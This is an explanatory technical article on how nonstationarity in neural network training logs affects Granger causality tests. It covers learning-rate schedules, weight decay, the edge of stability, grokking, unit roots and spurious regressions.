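# Nonstationarity in neural network training runs and what it does to Granger causality tests

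## What a Granger test computes on a training log

A Granger causality test checks whether past values of one time series, X, improve the prediction of another, Y, beyond what Y's own past provides. The economist Clive Granger proposed it in 1969. Economists still use it, neuroscientists apply it to brain recordings, and some machine-learning researchers now apply it to measurements logged during neural network training. The test's usual significance levels assume stationarity, which means, roughly, that the statistical behaviour of the series stays the same throughout. Training is meant to change the network, so this assumption is doubtful for training logs.

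### The training log

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, often millions of numbers, in many small steps to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. At each step, a program called the optimizer computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters roughly the opposite way. At regular intervals, the training program records a row of measurements, and the rows from one run make up its training log. Most logs include the loss on the training data and the loss or accuracy on data held back from training. Many also include the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) and the weight norm (the length of the vector of all parameters). Some researchers also log the effective rank of a weight matrix, which measures roughly how many directions the matrix uses. It equals $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$, where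 $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. The effective rank is 4 if the matrix has four equal singular values and the rest are zero, and it is close to 1 if one singular value is much larger than the others.

Some of these columns are related by definition. The table of standard diagnostics in *The Order Is The Message* (2026) includes the loss, the gradient norm, the weight norm and an update-to-weight ratio, $\eta\lVert g\rVert/\lVert\theta\rVert$, where $g$ is the gradient, $\theta$ the parameters and $\eta$ the learning rate, which scales each step. The ratio is calculated from the two norms, so it is related to them whether or not any of these quantities influences another. It also depends on $\eta$, which the experimenter usually varies over the run according to a schedule fixed in advance. A common schedule raises the learning rate from near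 zero during warmup and then lowers it along a cosine curve.

One reason to look for directions of influence in a training log is that a metric that reliably moves before another could serve as an early warning, and perhaps as something to act on. Such a warning would be useful in grokking, where test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted its training data. Training loss stays near zero throughout the wait and shows no sign of the coming jump.

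*Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) uses Granger tests outside grokking, on a training log from GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, with a checkpoint every 200 steps. The tests were run to find out whether a ratio computed from the model's recent parameter updates leads or trails the validation loss (the loss on held-out text). In one setting, the test from the loss to the ratio gave F = 54.4, and the test from the ratio to the loss gave F = 3.3.

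### Granger's definition

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, defined causality through prediction error. Let $U$ stand for all the information in the universe up to the previous moment, and $U - X$ for the same information with the series X taken out. Write $\sigma^2(Y \mid U)$ for the variance of the error that the best predictor of Y makes when it uses $U$. Then X causes Y, in Granger's sense, if

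$$\sigma^2(Y \mid U) < \sigma^2(Y \mid U - X).$$

(Granger's own statement has the letters the other way round.) If the inequality also holds with X and Y exchanged, Granger speaks of feedback.

No log contains all the information in the universe, and Granger conceded that this part of the definition was "completely unreal". He therefore replaced $U$ with a specified set of series and the best predictor with the best linear one. The resulting definition is much narrower than the word "causality" suggests. For two columns of a training log, the specified set contains only those columns and excludes the schedule, the order of the data and every other column.

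Granger also excluded deterministic series, which can be predicted exactly from their own past. His example is a pair of straight lines, $X_t = bt$ and $Y_t = c(t+1)$. Both $X_{t-1} + b$ and $(b/c)\,Y_{t-1}$ predict $X_t$ without error, and the data give no basis for choosing between them. A learning rate on a fixed schedule is also deterministic, so the definition does not properly apply to it, even though it is the quantity the experimenter most plainly controls.

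The spacing of the rows also affects the test. An influence that takes one time unit looks instantaneous in a record with one reading every two units, and Granger had shown in earlier work that a one-way influence can look like feedback when the readings are too far apart. The gradient at one optimizer step changes the weights at that same step, so a log with one row every 200 steps hides much of the interaction within single rows. *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences*, a review of causal methods, lists such subsampling among the known weaknesses of Granger causality.

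### Two regressions and an F statistic

The test compares two linear regressions for Y. The restricted regression uses only Y's own past:

$$Y_t = a_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j Y_{t-j} + e_t.$$

The full regression adds the past of X:

$$Y_t = a'_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} a'_j Y_{t-j} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j X_{t-j} + u_t.$$

Here $m$ is the lag order, the number of past logged values used, and $e_t$ and $u_t$ are the regression errors. With $m = 2$ and one log row every 200 optimizer steps, both regressions use values from up to 400 steps earlier.

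The full regression is one equation of a vector autoregression (VAR), a linear model that predicts each series from past values of all series. Horváth, Sultan and Ombao (2022), in *Granger Causality Using Neural Networks*, write the VAR for a whole vector of series $\mathbf{x}_t$ as

$$\mathbf{x}_t = \sum_{k=1}^{m} A^{(k)} \mathbf{x}_{t-k} + \mathbf{e}_t,$$

where each $A^{(k)}$ is a matrix of coefficients. Within this model, series $j$ fails to Granger-cause series $i$ exactly when the entry $A^{(k)}_{ij}$ is zero at every lag $k$. For two series this comes down to the null hypothesis $b_1 = \dots = b_m = 0$.

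Least squares fits each regression and leaves a residual sum of squares (RSS), the total of the squared errors. The full regression can never have the larger RSS on the same rows, since it could always set the $b_j$ to zero. So some drop is guaranteed, and the test has to judge whether the drop is bigger than $m$ useless columns would produce by luck. Cekic, Grandjean and Renaud, in *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience*, give the statistic as

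$$F = \frac{(RSS_r - RSS_{ur})/m}{RSS_{ur}/(T - 2m - 1)},$$

where $RSS_r$ belongs to the restricted regression, $RSS_{ur}$ to the full (unrestricted) one, and $T$ is the number of rows that the full regression predicts. The subtraction of $2m + 1$ accounts for its coefficients: one for each lagged value and one for the intercept. If the past of X adds nothing and the assumptions hold, F approximately follows an F distribution with $m$ and $T - 2m - 1$ degrees of freedom, and the p-value comes from there.

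Take a log with 202 rows and $m = 2$. The first two rows serve only as lags, which leaves $T = 200$ usable points. Suppose the restricted regression leaves an RSS of 110 and the full regression an RSS of 100. Then

$$F = \frac{10/2}{100/195} = 9.75.$$

The 5 percent cutoff for an F distribution with 2 and 195 degrees of freedom is about 3.04, and the p-value for 9.75 is about 0.00009. By the usual standard, X Granger-causes Y.

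Despite that tiny p-value, the past of X removed only about 9 percent of the squared error. Cekic and colleagues also describe a measure of strength, the logarithm of the ratio of the two residual variances, which here is $\ln 1.1 \approx 0.095$. Unlike F, it does not grow just because the training log is longer. The same proportional drop in error would give an F of almost 100 on 2,000 usable points, but only 2.25 on 50 points, with a p-value of about 0.12. Xu, who had roughly 50 checkpoints, warns of limited statistical power and advises caution with the p-values.

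Some software instead reports a Wald statistic, which requires fitting only the full regression. It tests whether all the $b_j$ are zero by comparison with a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom. In the example, the statistic is 19.5 (using the same estimate of the residual variance) and the 5 percent cutoff is 5.99, so the test still rejects the null hypothesis. Researchers usually choose the lag order with an information criterion, a score that balances fit against the number of coefficients, and Cekic and colleagues advise using the same order for both regressions.

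Testing the other direction means exchanging X and Y and fitting two new regressions. Both tests can come out positive. When they do, the larger F does not identify the true direction, because the difference between the two F values is not itself a test.

### Stationarity, unit roots and structural breaks

A series is weakly stationary if its mean is the same at every time and the covariance between its values at two times depends only on the gap between those times:

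$$E[Y_t] = \mu, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(Y_t, Y_{t-k}) = \gamma_k \quad \text{for all } t.$$

Setting $k = 0$ shows that the variance is constant as well. Late in a run at a constant learning rate, the gradient norm may be close to stationary. It fluctuates because each step uses a different random batch of data, but one stretch of a thousand steps can look much like the next. Over a whole run, starting from random initial weights, the gradient norm is not stationary.

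A unit root is one way for stationarity to fail. Suppose a series carries over a fraction $\phi$ of its last value and adds a fresh shock, $y_t = \phi y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$. If $\phi = 0.9$, about a tenth of any shock is left after 22 logged steps. If $\phi = 1$, the series has a unit root. It is then a random walk, and every shock stays in it permanently. The reference page *Stationarity in time series* shows that a walk from a fixed start has variance $t\sigma^2$ after $t$ steps, which grows without limit. The weight norm is a natural example because each update adds to the weights left by earlier updates. If a chance sequence of batches pushes the norm up and nothing in the training pulls it back, it continues from the higher level. Weight decay, an optimizer setting that shrinks the weights a little at every step, does pull it back, though possibly only weakly.

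A structural break is a change at one point in time in a series' mean, trend, variance or coefficients. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, illustrates it with $y_t = \rho y_{t-1} + \mu_t + e_t$, whose mean is $\mu_t/(1-\rho)$ while $\mu_t$ is constant. When $\rho = 0.9$, a small lasting shift in $\mu_t$ moves the mean by ten times as much. The validation loss in Xu's log has a clear break. It fell from 3.333 to 3.291 over 3,800 steps of pretraining, then to 3.162 within 200 steps, when the training data switched from one text collection to another and the learning rate went from a cosine schedule to a constant value. Test accuracy jumps far more in grokking.

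### Where the test needs stationarity

A computer can fit the two regressions to any columns of numbers and compute F, whether or not the series are stationary. The definition of Granger causality doesn't require stationarity either. Cekic and colleagues define it by comparing two conditional distributions of $Y_t$, one given only Y's past and one given the past of both X and Y, and these distributions may change with $t$. Granger recognized that causality might then be present at some times and absent at others, but he set this case aside because it led away from testable definitions.

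Nonstationarity causes problems as early as the fitting step, because each regression has one set of coefficients for the whole sample. *Attention-Dependent Modulation of Cortical Taste Circuits Revealed by Granger Causality*, a neuroscience paper, says the classical test requires fixed coefficient matrices, a constant noise covariance, and a stability condition that rules out unit roots and so makes the process weakly stationary. If $b_1$ is 0.5 in the first half of a run and −0.5 in the second, a single regression may give an estimate near zero, which describes neither half. Xu's data contain a similar reversal, though in correlations rather than regression coefficients. Over short windows, the ratio and the validation loss correlated at about −0.95 late in pretraining and at 0.70 to 0.90 soon after the switch of data.

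Stationarity matters again when the test converts F to a p-value. The cutoff of 3.04 comes from the distribution that F follows when X is useless and the model is right. On a nonstationary log, F can follow a different distribution, in which values above 3.04 are common even when X is useless. A random walk with a unit root has constant coefficients, so a single regression can describe it correctly, but the reference distribution for F may still be wrong. A break in the coefficients makes the single regression itself wrong, before the test computes any p-value.

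### Prediction and intervention

Suppose every assumption holds and F is 9.75. The past of X then carried information about Y that Y's own past lacked. Whether changing X would change Y is a separate matter, and Granger's paper contains a small example that shows why. Let a stationary series $A_t$ drive two others, with the letters again exchanged to match the usage here:

$$Y_t = A_{t-1} + \text{noise}, \qquad X_t = A_t + \text{noise}.$$

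X helps predict Y because it gives an early, noisy view of $A$. But X has no effect on Y, and its contribution disappears once $A$ is included as a predictor. In a training run, some unlogged property of the network could play the role of $A$. The learning rate could play a similar role, although it is deterministic and so does not fit the example exactly. Cekic and colleagues make the general point that a test can reject the null hypothesis for two jointly driven series even though manipulating one would not change the other.

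The standard formal account of intervention is the structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable responds when somebody sets the others by hand. Most methods that recover such models from observations alone assume that the data include every common cause, which cannot be checked from the data. Running Granger tests between every pair of columns in a log gives a summary graph, which records which series drive which without the time lags. Even when that assumption holds, a summary graph does not always correspond to a structural causal model, and so does not always support predictions about interventions, as Gong, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data*.

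The test can also miss a real influence. If X acts on Y within a few optimizer steps and the log has a row every 200, the effect may be over before the next row, even though an experiment would find it. *Decoding the causal drivers of spatial cellular topology*, a biology paper, treats Granger results as causal hypotheses that help to decide which experiments to run first. That seems sensible for training logs too, where the experiment is often practical. For example, one can rerun a small network from the same random seed with the gradient norm capped and see whether the other metric changes.

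## What changes during a training run

Some nonstationarity in a training log comes from the experimenter's choices, such as the learning-rate schedule and the mix of training data. Other changes come from the network's progress and would appear even with a constant learning rate and unchanging data. A falling loss shifts the mean of a series, while a change in learning rate can also alter a VAR's coefficients and noise.

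| Source | What changes in the log |
|---|---|
| Warmup | Coefficients and variance, gradually, early in the run |
| Cosine decay | Coefficients and variance, gradually, over most of the run |
| Warmup-stable-decay schedule | Coefficients and variance at both ends of the run, with a break in trend where the decay starts |
| Slow fall of the loss | Mean, as a trend |
| Weight decay wearing down the initial weights | Trend in the weight norm; also coefficients in networks with normalization layers |
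| Rising curvature | Coefficients and variance |
| Loss spikes | Mean and variance for a short time, sometimes coefficients for longer |
| New data mix | Mean, as a break; possibly variance and coefficients |
| Abrupt acquisition of a skill | Mean of the test metrics, as a break; trends in other metrics |

### The learning rate in a one-parameter model

Suppose a model has one parameter, $x$, and its loss is $\frac{1}{2}hx^2$. The curvature $h$ measures how sharply the loss bends upward around its minimum at $x = 0$, and the gradient is $hx$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, estimates the gradient from a random batch of data, so each estimate contains an error $\xi_t$. Assume that these errors have mean zero and variance $s^2$ and are independent from step to step. With $r$ for the learning rate, one step of SGD is

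$$x_{t+1} = x_t - r(hx_t + \xi_t) = (1 - rh)\,x_t - r\xi_t.$$

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, use this model to explain why SGD at a constant learning rate never settles at the minimum. It is also a first-order autoregression, $x_{t+1} = \phi x_t + \text{shock}$, with $\phi = 1 - rh$ and shocks of variance $r^2s^2$. If $rh$ lies between 0 and 2, the influence of the starting point dies away and the variance of $x$ approaches a constant, $V$. At that point one more step leaves the variance unchanged:

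$$V = (1 - rh)^2 V + r^2 s^2.$$

Since $1 - (1 - rh)^2 = rh(2 - rh)$, it follows that

$$V = \frac{r s^2}{h(2 - rh)}.$$

With $h = 1$ and a learning rate of $r = 0.1$, the autoregressive coefficient $\phi$ is 0.9 and the variance $V$ of the series is about $0.053\,s^2$. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 raises $\phi$ to 0.99 and lowers $V$ to about $0.0050\,s^2$. A shock then takes 229 steps to shrink to a tenth of its size, up from 22, and the variance of the shocks falls a hundredfold. A VAR treats the coefficients and the noise variance as constants, but the learning rate schedule has changed both and moved the series closer to a unit root.

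The variance of $x$ falls gradually after the cut. Its excess over the new value shrinks by about 2 percent per step, so after 100 steps the variance is still $0.011\,s^2$, more than twice its final value. It falls only because SGD multiplies the gradient noise by $r$. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) gives the variance of $x$ as $V = \omega^2/(rh(2-rh))$ when the noise has any fixed variance $\omega^2$. With such noise, the same cut would raise the variance of $x$ from about $5.3\,\omega^2$ to $50\,\omega^2$. In both cases, $\phi$ would move towards 1 by the same amount.

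Logs rarely record every step. With $k$ steps between rows, the coefficient from one row to the next is $(1 - rh)^k$. The cut raises this coefficient from 0.35 to 0.90 when rows are ten steps apart, but only from practically zero to 0.13 when they are 200 steps apart, which is still far from a unit root. A run that looks persistent in a dense log can therefore look almost memoryless if it is logged less often.

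Training logs usually record the loss rather than $x$ itself. The average loss in this model is $hV/2$, so cutting the learning rate also lowers the mean loss, from $0.026\,s^2$ to $0.0025\,s^2$. Part of the drop in loss after a learning rate cut therefore comes from smaller fluctuations around the minimum.

### Warmup, cosine decay and a long constant stretch

When the learning rate $r_t$ varies, the coefficient $\phi$ at step $t$ is $1 - r_t h$. Warmup therefore moves the series away from a unit root, and decay moves it back. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) uses a linear warmup that starts at 1 percent of the peak learning rate and lasts for 2 percent of the run, with a minimum of 100 updates and a maximum of 5,000. A run of 100,000 updates therefore warms up for 2,000 updates, or ten rows of a log that records every 200 steps. In the one-parameter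 model with $h = 1$ and a peak learning rate of 0.1, $\phi$ falls from 0.999 to 0.9 during warmup.

In a direction of high curvature, by contrast, with $h = 25$, $\phi$ starts at 0.975 and falls to zero when the learning rate reaches 0.04 and to −1 at 0.08. At the peak rate it is −1.5, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands 1.5 times as far away on the other side. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) finds that the distance from the minimum along such a direction grows at every step taken at the peak rate, but the lower rates of a warmup shrink it first, and a long enough warmup can prevent net growth over a run of fixed length.

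In real networks, the curvature also changes during warmup. *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) provides indirect evidence that this matters. In a search over schedules, linear regression, which has fixed curvature, did best with no warmup. The paper suggests that warmup helps deep networks because their curvature changes. If so, the coefficient during warmup cannot be calculated from the schedule alone, because $r$ and $h$ are both changing.

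Under cosine decay the coefficient drifts for most of the run. With $h = 1$ and a peak learning rate of 0.1, $\phi$ is 0.95 halfway through the decay and about 0.998 with a tenth of it left. Hu and colleagues applied cosine decay late in the training of a 675-million-parameter diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. They took checkpoints from a run at a constant learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and trained each for another 40,000 steps while the rate decayed to $10^{-6}$. Of the recipes they compared, decay together with weight averaging produced the least variation between checkpoints, but it also slowed further progress. They used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, so the result supports the direction of the effect but doesn't test the formula.

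Weight averaging also affects the variance of logged values. Many training programs evaluate the network on a running average of its weights, and Hu and colleagues derive how much variance this removes in the one-parameter model. If the average keeps 99 percent of its previous value at each step, the cut from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the variance of the average from about $0.0046\,s^2$ to $0.0025\,s^2$, while the variance of the unaveraged parameter falls tenfold. The same schedule can therefore affect two columns of one log quite differently if one is computed on raw weights and the other on averaged weights.

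A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) compares the loss to a river valley. During the constant phase, SGD bounces between the steep hillsides and moves slowly along the river. The final decay damps the bouncing, so the progress along the river becomes visible in the loss. In the training logs, the constant phase has roughly fixed coefficients and a slow trend. When the decay starts, the trend steepens and the variance begins to shrink, so the start of the decay is a natural place to look for a structural break.

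### Slow trends in the loss and the weights

The loss falls for a long time even when the settings stay fixed. With $r = 0.1$, a direction with curvature 1 closes most of its distance to the minimum within a few dozen steps, but one with curvature 0.001 needs 10,000 steps to close 63 percent. A network has directions of very different curvature, so its loss tends to fall quickly at first and then slowly. In the flat direction, $\phi$ is 0.9999, which is close to 1, so a slow trend and a near-unit root often occur together and may be indistinguishable in a short log.

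Weight decay adds another trend. AdamW multiplies the weights by $1 - r_t\lambda$ at each step, where $r_t$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight-decay setting, so the initial weights' contribution shrinks to about $\exp(-\lambda\sum_t r_t)$ of its original size. At a constant learning rate $r$, this gives a timescale of $1/(r\lambda)$ steps, which *Straight to Zero* (2025) describes as the period over which the weights average past updates. With $r = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the timescale is 10,000 steps, and about 5 percent of the initial contribution remains after 30,000. Under a learning-rate schedule, the remaining contribution also depends on earlier learning rates, so it can't be calculated from the current value of $r_t\lambda$ alone.

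AdamC, a variant of AdamW, also scales weight decay with the learning rate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) derives that, under AdamC, how close the weight norm gets to its stable value depends on the sum of the squared learning rates over the steps so far. Warmup and the end of a cosine schedule add little to this sum, so a norm that is still far from its stable value late in the run will probably stay far from it.

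Initial weights shrink while learning adds new weight. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) tracks the typical weight size in Pythia-70M, a small language model. It rose, overshot a target proportional to $\sqrt{r_t/\lambda}$, and then declined as the learning rate fell. Because the metric trended up and then down, subtracting a single straight line would have left both trends in place.

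Normalization layers tie the gradient norm to the weight norm. Such a layer rescales its input, so the loss depends on the direction of the preceding weight vector $w$ but not on its length. The gradient $g$ is then perpendicular to $w$, and for SGD with weight decay Pythagoras's theorem gives

$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2 = (1 - r\lambda)^2\lVert w_t\rVert^2 + r^2\lVert g_t\rVert^2.$$

*Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) assumes that an update leaves the norm of the weights $w$ unchanged. After dropping a tiny term, this gives $\lVert g\rVert/\lVert w\rVert = \sqrt{2\lambda/r}$, where $g$ is the gradient, $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $r$ is the learning rate. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the ratio is 0.045 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.14 at 0.01. In an image classifier trained at a constant learning rate, the ratio in every normalized layer quickly approached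 the predicted value and stayed there. Under a cosine schedule, the ratios followed the changing predicted value for most of the run. Near the end, the predicted value rose sharply, and the ratios rose too but lagged behind because the low learning rate slowed their adjustment.

In a 120-million-parameter language model trained on 200 billion tokens, the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end while the weight norm fell. Defazio notes that a run of 10 billion tokens is too short to show this. Defazio's proposed correction, AdamC, removed most of the late rise. A similar correction to SGD did the same for an image classifier, but left a slower upward drift in the gradient norm that Defazio's theory doesn't explain.

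The gradient norm can change during training even when the learning rate is constant. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) studies a training method that uses averaging instead of a decaying learning rate schedule. With this method, the gradient norm more than doubled over training at a weight decay of 0.05 and was more stable at 0.002.

Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, question whether a steady state exists at all. The effective step size, roughly $r/\lVert w\rVert^2$, determines how far one step turns the weight vector. At each step the schedule multiplies it by a factor $B_t$, and the growth of the weights divides it by another. A tenfold cut in the learning rate makes $B_t$ about 0.1 for a single step, so the effective step size drops abruptly and then recovers slowly as weight decay shrinks the weights. At a constant rate with weight decay,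 $B_t$ is slightly above 1. In a simplified regression problem that Amin and colleagues solve exactly, the balance between the two factors is then unstable and the system keeps oscillating. This seems to conflict with Defazio's steady ratios, but the solved problem has no gradient noise and unusually simple data, so it shows that such cycles are possible but not how common they are.

### Curvature and the edge of stability

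Rising curvature changes the coefficients even when the learning rate is constant. With $r$ fixed at 0.1, raising $h$ from 1 to 20 lowers $\phi$ from 0.9 through zero to −1. The stability limit is $h = 2/r = 20$, and the one-parameter model diverges above it.

Networks often train close to this limit. Researchers call the largest curvature in any direction the sharpness. Under full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the sharpness tends to climb to $2/r$ and hover there, while the loss keeps falling unevenly. They named this regime the edge of stability. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, describe motion in the sharpest direction as

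$$x_{t+1} = -(1 + r y_t)\,x_t - r\zeta_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/r$ and $\zeta_t$ is the gradient noise in that direction. The coefficient stays near −1 but isn't constant. Training pushes $y_t$ up, and large oscillations push it back down by an amount proportional to $x_t^2$. Because the push depends on the square, a linear VAR on $x$ and the sharpness could miss it entirely. A column that itself behaves like $x^2$, such as the loss, has a better chance of picking it up.

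With small batches, the sharpness levels off below $2/r$. Liao and colleagues attribute the gap to gradient noise, which enlarges the oscillations and so strengthens the downward push on sharpness. Their approximate formula, in which the gap is proportional to the noise variance, agreed with measurements on several small image classifiers. Changing the batch size mid-run can therefore shift the curvature and, with it, the coefficients. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, had earlier found that the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches, does reach $2/r$ under SGD.

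Not every run reaches the edge of stability. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small image classifiers for 200,000 steps with ten optimizer configurations and learning rates from $10^{-7}$ up to the point where training failed. At low rates the sharpness ended below its initial value, at moderate rates it rose, and at high rates it settled at a value inversely proportional to the learning rate. This inverse relation holds across runs with different constant rates. If it also held within a run as the rate slowly decayed, $\phi$ would stay near −1 in the sharpest direction but move towards 1 in the flatter ones, so no single number would describe the effect of the schedule.

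An alternating series is easy to miss in a log. If $\phi$ is −0.98 and the log has a row every ten steps, the coefficient from row to row is $(-0.98)^{10}$, or about 0.82, so the logged series looks smooth and persistent.

### Spikes, new data and new skills

Training near the edge also produces some loss spikes. Andreyev and Beneventano found that a run of high-curvature batches can make SGD overshoot, so that the loss jumps. The batch curvature spikes, drops quickly, and then starts its slow climb back to $2/r$. In a sparse log the spike may be a single outlying row, but the lower curvature afterwards changes the coefficients for as long as the climb takes. Some spikes are harmless or even useful. In *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, many of the best schedules exceeded the stability limit for a while, and their loss rose before it fell. Other spikes ruin the run.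 Hu and colleagues ran AdamW at a constant learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-4}$, four times their usual rate, and after about 218,700 steps the run produced only invalid numbers.

In the one-parameter model, a new mix of data can simultaneously change the position of the minimum, the curvature $h$ and the noise variance $s^2$. The log then has a break in the mean, and possibly in the coefficients and variance. How abrupt the break looks depends on the learning rate. With $h = 1$, the parameter covers 90% of the distance to its new minimum in 22 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and in 229 steps at 0.01. In the GPT-2 log described earlier, the schedule and the data changed at the same time, so the log alone is not enough to determine which change caused the break.

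The order of the data may matter even when the mix stays the same. In a modular-arithmetic experiment in *The Order Is The Message*, models trained on two fixed orders of the same examples reached 99.5 percent test accuracy by epochs 487 and 659 (an epoch is one pass through the data). With reshuffling at every epoch, test accuracy was 0.30 percent after 5,000 epochs. This is a single-author preprint about one small task, but it suggests that the errors in successive gradients need not behave like independent noise.

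Skills can also appear suddenly with no change in the settings. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97 at a constant learning rate. Every network fitted its training data within 250 steps, but the grokking onset ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000, depending on the random seed. The timing of the break therefore can't be predicted from the schedule or from another run. The break also takes many steps. In a simpler network trained on the same task, test accuracy averaged 37 percent at step 10,000 and passed 95 percent around step 12,600, which would span 13 rows of a log written every 200 steps.

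Other metrics keep changing after test accuracy has stopped. In the simpler network, the norm of the first weight matrix grew from 726 to 1,040 between steps 20,000 and 100,000, while test accuracy stayed at 100 percent and so had no variation to predict. Mehendale and Chopra traced this growth to how AdamW scales its steps. The optimizer divides each step by the recent gradient size plus a tiny constant, which is usually there only to avoid division by zero. Once the gradients became smaller than the constant, the division stopped adapting to them, and AdamW behaved like plain gradient descent with momentum at an enormous effective learning rate, even though the logged rate stayed at 0.001.

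### Which stretches are close to stationary

The parts of a run most likely to be stationary are long stretches with a constant learning rate, data mix and batch size that begin well after the last change and contain no spike or jump in ability. In the one-parameter model, such a stretch is exactly stationary once the transient has died away. Real networks differ from the model, and some of the differences affect this conclusion more than others.

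Momentum, which adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to the current one, only makes the autoregression longer. As *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) describes, the update becomes a second-order recursion:

$$x_{t+1} = (1 + \beta - rh)\,x_t - \beta x_{t-1} - r\xi_t.$$

The series is still stationary if $rh$ is between 0 and $2(1+\beta)$, but a model with one lag would be wrong. Going through the data in epochs also makes the gradient errors within an epoch negatively correlated, because the batches together cover the whole dataset and their errors tend to cancel. Adding more lags can account for part of this correlation.

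Variation in curvature from batch to batch is more serious. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, give the curvature a variance $\Gamma$ across batches and obtain

$$V = \frac{r s^2}{h(2 - rh) - r\Gamma}.$$

With $h = 1$ and $r = 0.1$, a $\Gamma$ of 10 doubles the variance to about $0.11\,s^2$, and with a $\Gamma$ of 19 or more, the variance never settles at a finite value. So having $rh$ between 0 and 2 does not guarantee stationarity.

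Nearly flat directions in the loss are another source of nonstationarity. Ignashin and colleagues started 50 independent SGD runs from the same point in a 6.6-million-parameter language model, at three learning rates. In the 20 sharpest directions, the variance across runs levelled off at a value proportional to the learning rate, as the theory predicts. In nearly flat directions, the theory predicts that the variance grows with the number of steps, as in a random walk, and in a smaller model it did so for as long as they observed it. Their analysis holds only near a point where the average gradient is zero, so it describes a late plateau better than the early part of a run.

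During a loss plateau, a metric that depends mostly on sharp directions may settle within hundreds of steps, while the weight norm, which adds up all directions, may still be drifting. The weight norm takes roughly $1/(r\lambda)$ steps to settle, where $r$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and weight decay of 0.1, this is about 33,000 steps, so the weight norm may not have settled even if the loss has been flat for 10,000 steps.

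## How trends, breaks and changing noise produce false results

A metric that drifts like a random walk, as the weight norm may during a long loss plateau, can seem related to another metric when it isn't. Economists call this a spurious regression. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 values long, and regressed one on the other without any lagged values. The usual test at the 5 percent level gave a significant result in 76 of 100 simulations. With five independent walks as predictors, the rate was 96 percent.

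The usual formula makes the standard error too small because it treats the regression errors as independent. If X is irrelevant, those errors are just the movements of Y, and in a random walk each value is close to the one before. Fifty such values contain much less information than 50 independent ones. In a first set of simulations with one predictor, the t statistic averaged 4.5 in absolute value, while the theoretical average is about 0.8. Granger and Newbold concluded that a valid cutoff would have been about 11.2 instead of 2.

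A unit root isn't necessary for this. Granger and Newbold quote a formula for the variance of the sample correlation $R$ between two independent series that carry over fractions $\phi_x$ and $\phi_y$ of their last values:

$$\mathrm{var}(R) = \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1+\phi_x\phi_y}{1-\phi_x\phi_y}.$$

With both fractions at 0.9, 200 rows give the same variance as about 21 independent rows. More data does not reduce false rejections either. Wu, You and Zou (2016), in *On spurious regressions with trending variables*, simulated such pairs and found false rejections in 44 percent of samples of 50 values and 53 percent of samples of 10,000. For random walks, Phillips (1986) proved in *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics* that the t and F statistics grow without limit as the sample grows, so false rejections become more common in longer samples.

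### Unit roots in a Granger test

A Granger test has some protection, because both of its regressions include Y's own past. If Y is a random walk, $Y_{t-1}$ accounts for all of its persistence and leaves only the fresh shock as the error. But F may still not follow the F distribution. To see why, take two lags of X and rewrite their contribution as

$$b_1X_{t-1} + b_2X_{t-2} = (b_1+b_2)\,X_{t-1} - b_2\,(X_{t-1}-X_{t-2}).$$

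Sims, Stock and Watson (1990), in *Inference in Linear Time Series Models with Some Unit Roots*, showed that estimated coefficients on stationary, mean-zero predictors follow the usual normal distribution in large samples. If X is a random walk, its change from one row to the next is such a predictor, so $b_2$ causes no difficulty. But the sum $b_1+b_2$ multiplies the random walk itself, and the null hypothesis requires this sum to be zero too. In a three-variable example, Sims and colleagues found that F then has a nonstandard distribution that depends on other properties of the series, and a researcher would have to compute it numerically.

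The exception is cointegration, where each series has a unit root but some weighted combination of them is stationary. The norms of two layers might drift together in this way. If the stationary combination includes X, another way of rewriting the regression makes $b_1+b_2$ the coefficient on that combination, and the usual cutoff is valid in large samples.

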